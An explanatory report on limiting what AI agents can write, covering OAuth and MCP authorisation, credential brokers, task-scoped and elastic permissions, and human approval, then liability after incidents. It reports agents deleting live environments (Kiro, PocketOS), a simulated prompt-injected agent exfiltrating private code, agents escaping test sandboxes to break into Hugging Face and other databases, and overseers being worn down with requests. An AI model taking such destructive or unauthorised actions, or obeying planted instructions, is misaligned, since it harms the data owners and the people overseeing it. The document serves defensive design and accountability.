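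The arguments an agent passes to a tool are harder to restrict. OAuth, a standard for letting one program use another on someone's behalf, usually grants broad permissions such as `email.send`, which doesn't limit who receives the email. An extension to OAuth can carry the details of a single transaction, but Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for describing what a person approved in a form that the receiving service can enforce.

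Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, so delegated access needs its own limit. A helper that only has to summarise tickets shouldn't inherit the right to change orders. Tokens called macaroons make this easy because an agent can add conditions to its token before passing it on.

### The agent's identity and the user's

The request in the shop names both the agent and Maria, but many agents show only one identity to the systems they use. If the agent logged in as Maria, its changes would be hidden among hers. If it used a separate account, that account would need enough rights for every employee the agent serves. An employee with fewer rights could then get the agent to do things that employee isn't allowed to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

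*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers are converging on a third arrangement, "on-behalf-of" delegation. The agent proves its own identity and shows whose request it is carrying out. Whoever issues the access can then refuse anything that either the agent or the user has no right to do.

The agent has to prove who it is before it has any credential. In Surapani and colleagues' design, the platform that runs the agent confirms its identity. This identity lets the agent request access but not write to the database. Anyone who copied it would still have to get each request past the policy check.

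An agent approved to read a calendar becomes more powerful if someone later connects it to email, even though its code hasn't changed. Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool. They also warn that if registration is too much work, employees will run unregistered agents with borrowed keys, and no issuer will check what those agents do.

### What the MCP specification requires

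Many agents reach databases through MCP servers. The protocol's current version, dated 28 July 2026, bases its authorisation on OAuth, which people know from buttons such as "Log in with Google". Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes this sequence:

1. The agent's client program sends the MCP server a request without a token.
2. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document that identifies its authorisation server, which issues tokens. It should also list the scopes the request needs.
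3. The client opens a browser, where the user approves the access.
4. The authorisation server issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request.

The rules differ in strength. The ones on token lifetimes and on passing tokens along are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Using authorisation at all | Optional |
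| Rejecting tokens meant for another server | Required |
| Passing the client's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Issuing short-lived tokens | Recommended |
| Requesting only the necessary scopes | Recommended |

Because of the required check, a token stolen from one MCP server shouldn't work at another. But the sequence applies only to servers that an agent contacts over HTTP. A server that runs on the developer's own machine and communicates directly with the client should instead take its credentials from the environment. A database server often reads them from the `DATABASE_URL` variable, without anyone approving access in a browser.

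The specification also makes access grow as the agent works. Suppose Maria's agent has a token for reading orders and tries to change one. The server refuses and names the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. If Maria then asks for a refund, the next token covers reading, changing and refunding. A developer who wants to limit access to one task has to add that limit, for example by discarding the token when the task ends.

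Model Context Protocol's draft security guidance recommends starting with low-risk read access and warns against catch-all scopes. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. The guidance reasons that a general-purpose client can't determine which scopes it needs, so the authorisation server and the user should decide. In practice, this may leave a tired user to review a long list of scopes.

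An agent that works overnight may need a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the new version of MCP clarifies how clients can get refresh tokens. But an agent that can keep renewing a five-minute access token effectively has standing access.

None of these rules apply to the connection between the MCP server and the database. In the Supabase demonstration, the server connected as `service_role`, so a narrower token for the agent would have helped only if the server had enforced the token's limits on each query.

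### Letting a broker keep the secret

A broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to an agent's request. One example is the proxy that keeps git credentials away from the web version of Claude Code. With a more general broker, the agent names a connector, such as "github", and the broker adds the matching credential only if the request is going to that connector's address.

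*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests one such broker, Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for its maker, Corvic AI, and ran the tests in their own account. On 27 September 2026, they gave code in the product's sandbox one connector at a time, first for FRED, a source of economic data, and then for GitHub. They ran 16 checks and recorded the expected result of each beforehand.

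To test whether an agent could find the credential, the code searched 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files, and found nothing. It also sent requests to three echo services, websites that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's interface rejected a request because it had no credential, so the broker hadn't attached the GitHub one. A request to GitHub succeeded, though the code supplied no credential. This last check was needed because a sandbox with no working connectors would have passed all the others.

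All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work because the broker put the key in the request's header, and FRED requires it in the web address. The researchers scored this failure separately because it exposed nothing. They call the study small and purposive, and list several attacks they didn't try, including redirects that might send a credential to another address.

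More importantly for a production database, all the requests to outside services were read-only. A broker hides the credential but doesn't reduce what the credential permits. The researchers acknowledge this in their ratings of eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale up to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connector with too many rights falls only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, though their order is plausible.

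A broker would have prevented the PocketOS deletion if it had held the only copy of Crane's token and the staging task had not been given a Railway connector. But if the task had been given a connector backed by the same account token, the broker would have attached that token to the deletion request.

### Predicting what a task needs

Maria's request named one order and one change, so a program could work out which permissions the agent needed. That is much harder for a request like "Sort out last week's complaints", because nobody knows before reading the complaints whether the agent will have to change an address, cancel an order or do nothing. This difficulty is the most common objection to granting access for one task only.

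Predicting each task's permissions removed far more exposure than department limits did in Noyan's test, which also shows how often such predictions fail. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the 600 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six worked examples, and a simple model based on word frequencies. Each of the 15 permissions had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31.

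| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a needed permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

The small model was stricter about granting permissions than Claude Haiku. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for use should deny a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be needed (a precision of at least 0.90). Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

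Scopes derived from ordinary language can also be too wide. A quarter of the small model's unneeded grants were for a single permission, reading the database. That permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, and Noyan argues that splitting it would now help more than a better classifier. An attacker may also influence the task description. If Maria pastes a customer's ticket into her request, the classifier also reads the ticket and may grant permissions the customer asks for in it. Noyan tested only legitimate tasks, so the results don't show how often this would work.

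As a backstop, Noyan added fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and sending web requests. The rules had no effect when the classifier was also running. When Noyan removed the classifier and left only the department limits, the rules cut 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. A rule that blocked an agent only when it tried to use the second permission would have allowed those tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested such a rule.

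Denials are a serious problem because if an agent fails on one task in five, an impatient colleague will soon give it an administrator's password. A company can start by logging what the classifier would have denied, without blocking anything. Once the company turns on blocking, a denied agent can ask for the missing permission instead of failing, as in MCP. For repetitive work such as changing an order's status, the company can also write the rule by hand instead of relying on the classifier's prediction.

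### Access that grows and returns

Parkinson and colleagues propose a different way to handle unpredictable tasks, called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of rights. It can gain more within limits its owner has set, but each addition expires after a set time and uses units from a budget. A ceiling forbids some rights and combinations of rights, however much of the budget remains.

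In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed charging staff risk tokens for access to secret documents. Later researchers worried that constantly weighing prices would burden people. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, but it has no natural reason to save its budget.

While the agent holds borrowed rights, it pays this much per minute:

`cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...)`

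Each right has a weight *w*, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The factor *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, and equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present in the session.

The main forbidden combination has three parts, much like Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. With one part present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses outright to grant access that would add the third. A part still counts after the agent gives up the access that introduced it, because the agent may retain what it read.

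Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simulated coding agent that has 600 units and earns 5 more per minute. To repair a program, it borrows read access for 12 minutes and adds write access only for the last 6, which uses 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

In a second simulation, the agent receives planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. It opens one private repository per minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. The ceiling blocks publication. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories it has opened.

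These simulations only show how the rules work with numbers the researchers chose. No experiment has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices. The closest evidence is the test of privilege labels, which made most models use powerful tools less often.

If the issuer works correctly, the budget guarantees a limit on how much access an agent has and for how long. In an hour, an agent with 600 units and no extra credit from its owner can spend at most 900, enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour at the lowest price. But the budget doesn't limit the damage the agent does with that access. Ten seconds of write access costs half a unit and is long enough to empty a table. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore prohibit irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

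The guarantee also fails if the agent can get credentials elsewhere, such as a forgotten token in a file. And the ceiling can block ordinary work. For example, a support agent that has read a customer's ticket and looked up the address already has two parts of the forbidden combination. If the shop labels order updates as the third, the agent can't change the order in the same session.

### Asking a person before a write

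Del Rosario and colleagues say an agent should wait for a person's approval before actions such as writing to a production database. The usual objection is that people approve requests without reading them, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did let a clearly dangerous command through.

Attackers can exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks on the human overseer, for example by wearing them down with requests.

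One remedy is to ask the owner less often. In the simulated attack, the agent made 22 requests that its budget didn't cover, but the owner got a single question about 22 private repositories during a task that was only supposed to summarise issues. A single question like this is easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues also want the issuer to write the explanation from facts it recorded itself, because planted text may control the agent's account of what it is doing.

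The approval prompt could also show Maria how many orders an update would change, instead of the command itself. To find out, a gateway could run the update in a transaction, count the affected rows and cancel it. Maria doesn't need to know SQL to notice the difference between "1 order" and "48,210 orders". The gateway should count again when it runs the update for real, since the data may have changed in the meantime.

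No one has shown that better prompts solve the problem. A company can withhold permission for any action the agent never needs, so it shouldn't rely on approval to stop that action.

### Who has to build what

Several organisations have to cooperate before an agent can get access for one task. The official edition of the Singapore guidance, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), begins its principles for agents with least privilege and traceable identity. For keeping records, approving deployment and resisting attacks, it divides the work as follows:

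| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Test the model against attacks before release |
| Agent developers | Log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning; let users inspect what the agent did; keep testing the agent against attacks |
| Deployers | Protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts; decide how much autonomy to grant and when to restrict it; test the connected tools and their settings |
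| Cloud platforms | Offer testing infrastructure, such as automated scans for vulnerabilities |

If several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent. The logs also need protection, because they can contain customers' data and the arguments of sensitive calls.

Under this division, the shop decides whether its agent may write to the orders table, even if it bought the agent from another company. The shop can also make that permission depend on events. AWS, for example, recommends systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when they detect a security problem.

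But a deployer can only choose among the permissions its suppliers offer. Crane, for example, could not have restricted a Railway token to domain commands.

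## Who is responsible when an agent writes where it should not?

When an agent does damage, the company running it and the companies that supplied it can blame one another. Amazon was both operator and supplier in December 2025, when engineers at AWS, its cloud business, were using Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to change a live system on the company's cloud. The system went down for 13 hours, and Amazon and some of its employees gave different explanations.

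### The Kiro outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four unnamed people. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, they said that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

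Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error in configuring a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on in AWS). The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon had earlier said that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", in a statement quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

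Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* responds that although a person could have made this error, an AI agent made it. Amazon's explanation of why the deletion was possible is compatible with what the newspaper's sources say about why it happened. Amazon's rebuttal does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

Calling the AI tool's involvement a "coincidence" would be fair if an engineer working by hand had been just as likely to choose deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one outage can't show whether they are. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out that AWS never released its internal report, so outsiders can't check the details.

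The two sides also disagreed about which part of Amazon was affected by a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

None of these accounts mentions a deleted database. Amazon says its database services were unaffected, but that refers to the services it sells, not to whatever Cost Explorer used to store its own data. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes the deletion as a teardown and replacement by CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. CloudFormation can also manage databases, so an agent with the same permissions could destroy one by making the same choice.

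Amazon's main announced change was mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder reports that the agents had previously worked with an operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve their changes. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A colleague who approves an engineer's access also hasn't reviewed a deletion that an agent later proposes.

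A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the outages, according to Fortune. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that an engineering team's error caused it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) traces the trouble to inaccurate advice that an agent took from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice, the agent contributed to the outage without needing write access.

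### Classifying an incident from its records

"User error" and "rogue AI" are both poor descriptions of where an agent's access came from. An investigator can find out more by answering five questions from logs and settings, without relying on the agent's own explanation:

| Question | Where to look | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Which identity made the change? | The log of the system that carried it out | A role that an engineer was using |
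| Who issued the credential? | The administrators' records | Amazon |
| What did it permit at the time? | The role's permissions on that day | More than Amazon expected, including the deletion |
| Did someone give it to the agent for this task? | The agent's settings, the prompt and the harness's log | Apparently yes, since engineers let Kiro work on the issue |
| Which instruction or control failed? | The prompt, company rules and approval records | No known instruction, and no required review |

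The cloud provider's or database's log may show only the engineer's role. To tell Kiro's commands from the engineer's, the investigator has to match the times of the logged commands with the harness's record of tool calls. The investigator also needs the permissions that were in force on the day of the accident, because administrators tend to narrow a role soon afterward.

The answers then lead to a classification:

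1. If the access came from a software flaw or a guessed password, the incident is a break-in.
2. If the credential was valid but nobody gave it to the agent, the agent found it and exceeded its granted privileges by using it.
3. If someone did give it to the agent, the investigator compares its scope with the task. Any surplus is an excessive permission.
4. In all of these cases, the investigator checks whether the idea for the write came from text by an outsider, which would make the agent a confused deputy.
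5. If the agent also broke an instruction, that is a separate finding.

The public evidence indicates that Kiro used access people had given it, through a role with excessive permissions. Nothing in it suggests that the agent exceeded its privileges or disobeyed anyone. Amazon's unpublished records could change this conclusion. For example, if they showed that Kiro had switched by itself to a role the engineer had never selected, its access would count as found rather than given.

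Deciding whether someone gave the agent a credential will often be the hardest step. A sensible test is whether the person who started the agent selected the credential for it, or expected programs working on that task to load it. The token at PocketOS meets neither condition. But finding that an agent exceeded its privileges doesn't show who should have prevented it.

### Who should have prevented it?

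Amazon's "user error" explanation is the usual argument for holding the operator, the person or company that runs the agent, responsible. The operator decides where the agent runs and which accounts it can use, and only the operator knows which systems are live and what the task requires. The argument is strong when an operator gives the agent an administrator's role and lets it work unattended, but weaker when the operator had no practical way to find out what a credential allowed or had no narrower credential to choose.

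The agent's maker has more experience of what goes wrong than any one customer, because it hears about accidents from many customers, each of which may be facing its first. The maker also chooses the default settings, and its advertising affects how closely people supervise the agent. When Replit separated development from production, it protected customers who had never considered the risk. But the maker of a general coding agent can't know which of a customer's databases matters, and many customers switch off the approval prompts it provides.

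A platform that issues tokens with broad permissions can prevent the same loss for all its customers, whether an agent, a script or a tired employee sends the command. Railway did this when it added a delay to deletions after the dispute with PocketOS. A platform can argue that it can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one if both arrive with a valid token. That is reasonable for a single request, but it doesn't excuse a platform that offers no tokens with narrower permissions or makes them hard to find.

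The model's developer is responsible for how often the model chooses a dangerous command, because customers can't retrain it. The wide gaps between models in Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that training makes a large difference. The developer can answer that it never sees the customer's setup, and that the same command is harmless in a test copy and ruinous in production. This answer doesn't help when the developer runs the agent itself. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of states considers the Hugging Face intrusion evidence that OpenAI failed to test its technology responsibly.

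In the Kiro outage, Amazon made the agent, operated it and ran the platform. A customer who couldn't open Cost Explorer therefore had reason to hold Amazon responsible whether the fault lay with Kiro or with an employee's role. Blaming the role still protected a product, since GeekWire notes that Amazon sells such agents to its cloud customers.

### How one incident can have several causes

Engineers and lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the damage would have happened without it. On the reported facts, the Kiro outage needed at least three things:

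`outage = role that permits deletion AND agent that chooses deletion AND no effective review`

The environment would have survived if any one of the three had been missing, so all three are causes, and blame doesn't divide into shares that add up to 100%. A narrower role would have prevented the whole outage, and so would a better choice by Kiro. When Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error", it wrongly assumed that finding one cause rules out the other.

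The test is weak when there is more than one way to do the damage. Suppose a project folder contains two tokens, and either can delete the production database. If the agent uses one, narrowing that token would have made no difference, because the agent could have tried the other. By this test, neither token's scope caused the loss, although both were carelessly broad. An investigator should therefore also ask whether fixing several faults together would have prevented the loss.

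The test also includes causes that nobody would be blamed for. The outage would not have happened if CloudFormation had been unable to delete anything, but nobody blames Amazon for including a delete function. Blame requires more than causation, usually that someone could have foreseen the harm and had a reasonable way to avoid it. The senior employee's comment, "entirely foreseeable," is therefore a stronger criticism of Amazon than the claim that an AI caused the outage.

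### Off limits, or merely misused?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes a distinction similar to the one between exceeding privileges and misusing them. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and exceeding authorised access, which means using that access "to obtain or alter information" that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

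The Supreme Court interpreted these words in a 2021 case, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login to a law enforcement database but was allowed to use it only for police work. He searched it for licence plate information in return for money. The government argued that he wasn't "entitled so to obtain" the information, because the rules prohibited searches for that purpose. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to the method, which was using a computer he was authorised to access. On his reading, if he could look up a plate for police work, he was entitled to obtain that information by computer, whatever his motive.

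Six of the nine justices agreed with him. In the Court's example, a user who is allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X doesn't break this law by opening Y for a forbidden purpose, but may break it by taking information from X. The law professor Orin Kerr, quoted in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, says a violation requires someone "to bypass a gate that is down".

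Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed. He compared computers to land, where a person allowed in for one purpose trespasses by using that entry for another. His view is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's broader sense of "unauthorised", which covers any change the owner doesn't want. The majority's reading is the law, though most people whose agent had deleted their records would probably agree with Thomas.

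The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can close a gate or only technology can, a question that matters for agents. The Congressional Research Service illustrates it with two workplace rules. If employees may use their computers only for business, an employee who plays a game breaks the rule without violating the CFAA. If they are banned from opening the games folder at all, opening it might violate the CFAA even if the folder has no password.

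Instructions to an agent differ in the same way. "Use this database only for sales reports" limits the purpose, while "never open the payments table" puts an area off limits. If a person did what the agent in the web shop might do, the majority's reasoning would probably give these results:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleting cancelled orders with `app_user`, against instructions | Misuse of access, so not exceeding authorised access |
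| Dropping the orders table with an administrator's password from an old script | Entering an area that is off limits |
| Opening a table that the owner has banned but `app_user` can read | Unsettled |

Van Buren only read information, so applying his case to writes takes an extra step, though the definition also covers altering information. The Congressional Research Service describes one reading under which a password counts for less as a barrier if its owner shares it and lets people use it. A company that left an administrator's password where its agents routinely read files might therefore face the argument that it had allowed the access itself.

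The CFAA has little bearing on most deletions by agents that people ran on their own systems. Lemkin and Grigorev were entitled to use their databases, and so was whoever ran Kiro at Amazon. Contracts with suppliers are more likely to determine who pays for such losses.

### When the actor is software

An agent is not a legal person. It can't own property, sign a contract or stand trial, so a court has to attribute its actions to a person or company, or to nobody. In August 2026, a US appeals court became the first to consider this question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

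Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who has logged in. The user had agreed to this access, but Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Amazon complained that Comet didn't identify itself and that the company couldn't tell the assistant's activity from a human's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

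A 2016 ruling seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out a company even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this approach to AI agents before Amazon sued. On 9 March a district judge found that Amazon would probably win, and temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts.

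The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August, for reasons explained in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision for the same reason.

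The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Websites can still enforce their terms as contracts. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

A coding agent on a developer's laptop resembles Comet because it sends its commands from the user's machine. Ropes & Gray expects that a court might decide differently about an agent that connects to a database from its maker's servers. The reasoning also offers little protection to OpenAI and Anthropic for the break-ins during their tests, since no outside user was operating those agents.

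Intent is a harder problem. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a test system, and it uses a stranger's password to enter another company's database. If the agent is only a tool, the developer accessed that database. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and neither the developer nor the agent's maker intended the agent to enter it. A court might then find that nobody had committed this offence, even though someone had entered an off-limits database.

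In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, who had released one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the damage. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, so his case is a useful precedent against someone who sends an agent to break in, and much less useful against someone who gave it an ordinary task.

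### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The suit relies on a state law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both concern how the company ran its business, so the case doesn't depend on finding a person who intended the break-in.

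California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several allegations about safeguards:

- OpenAI puts protections on its released models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments.
- It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the intrusion, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and by its own account it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.
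- It assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight.

A company can't measure what a model can do if filters keep stopping it, so removing them for a test doesn't by itself show carelessness. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI removed them without making sure that the sandbox would contain the model and that someone would notice an escape.

California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The incidents could range from blocked connections to serious intrusions, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all of them.

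The complaint refers to unauthorised access to and attacks on databases, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. If California means the Australian incidents that Majid and colleagues traced, it will have to prove more than they could show from public data. The opening allegations don't mention changes to the health records.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Anthropic's incidents support his point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but a competitor's similar failure doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

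The state wants a court order to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. The case has barely begun, and Bonta's allegations remain unproven. On 22 November, he was still explaining to the public why he had filed it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

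A ruling against OpenAI could establish what care a developer must take when it tests dangerous models. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI developed the models, built the environment they ran in and started the agents itself. The ruling would therefore offer less guidance in a case like PocketOS, where the customer, the agent's maker, the hosting platform and the model's developer were four separate companies.
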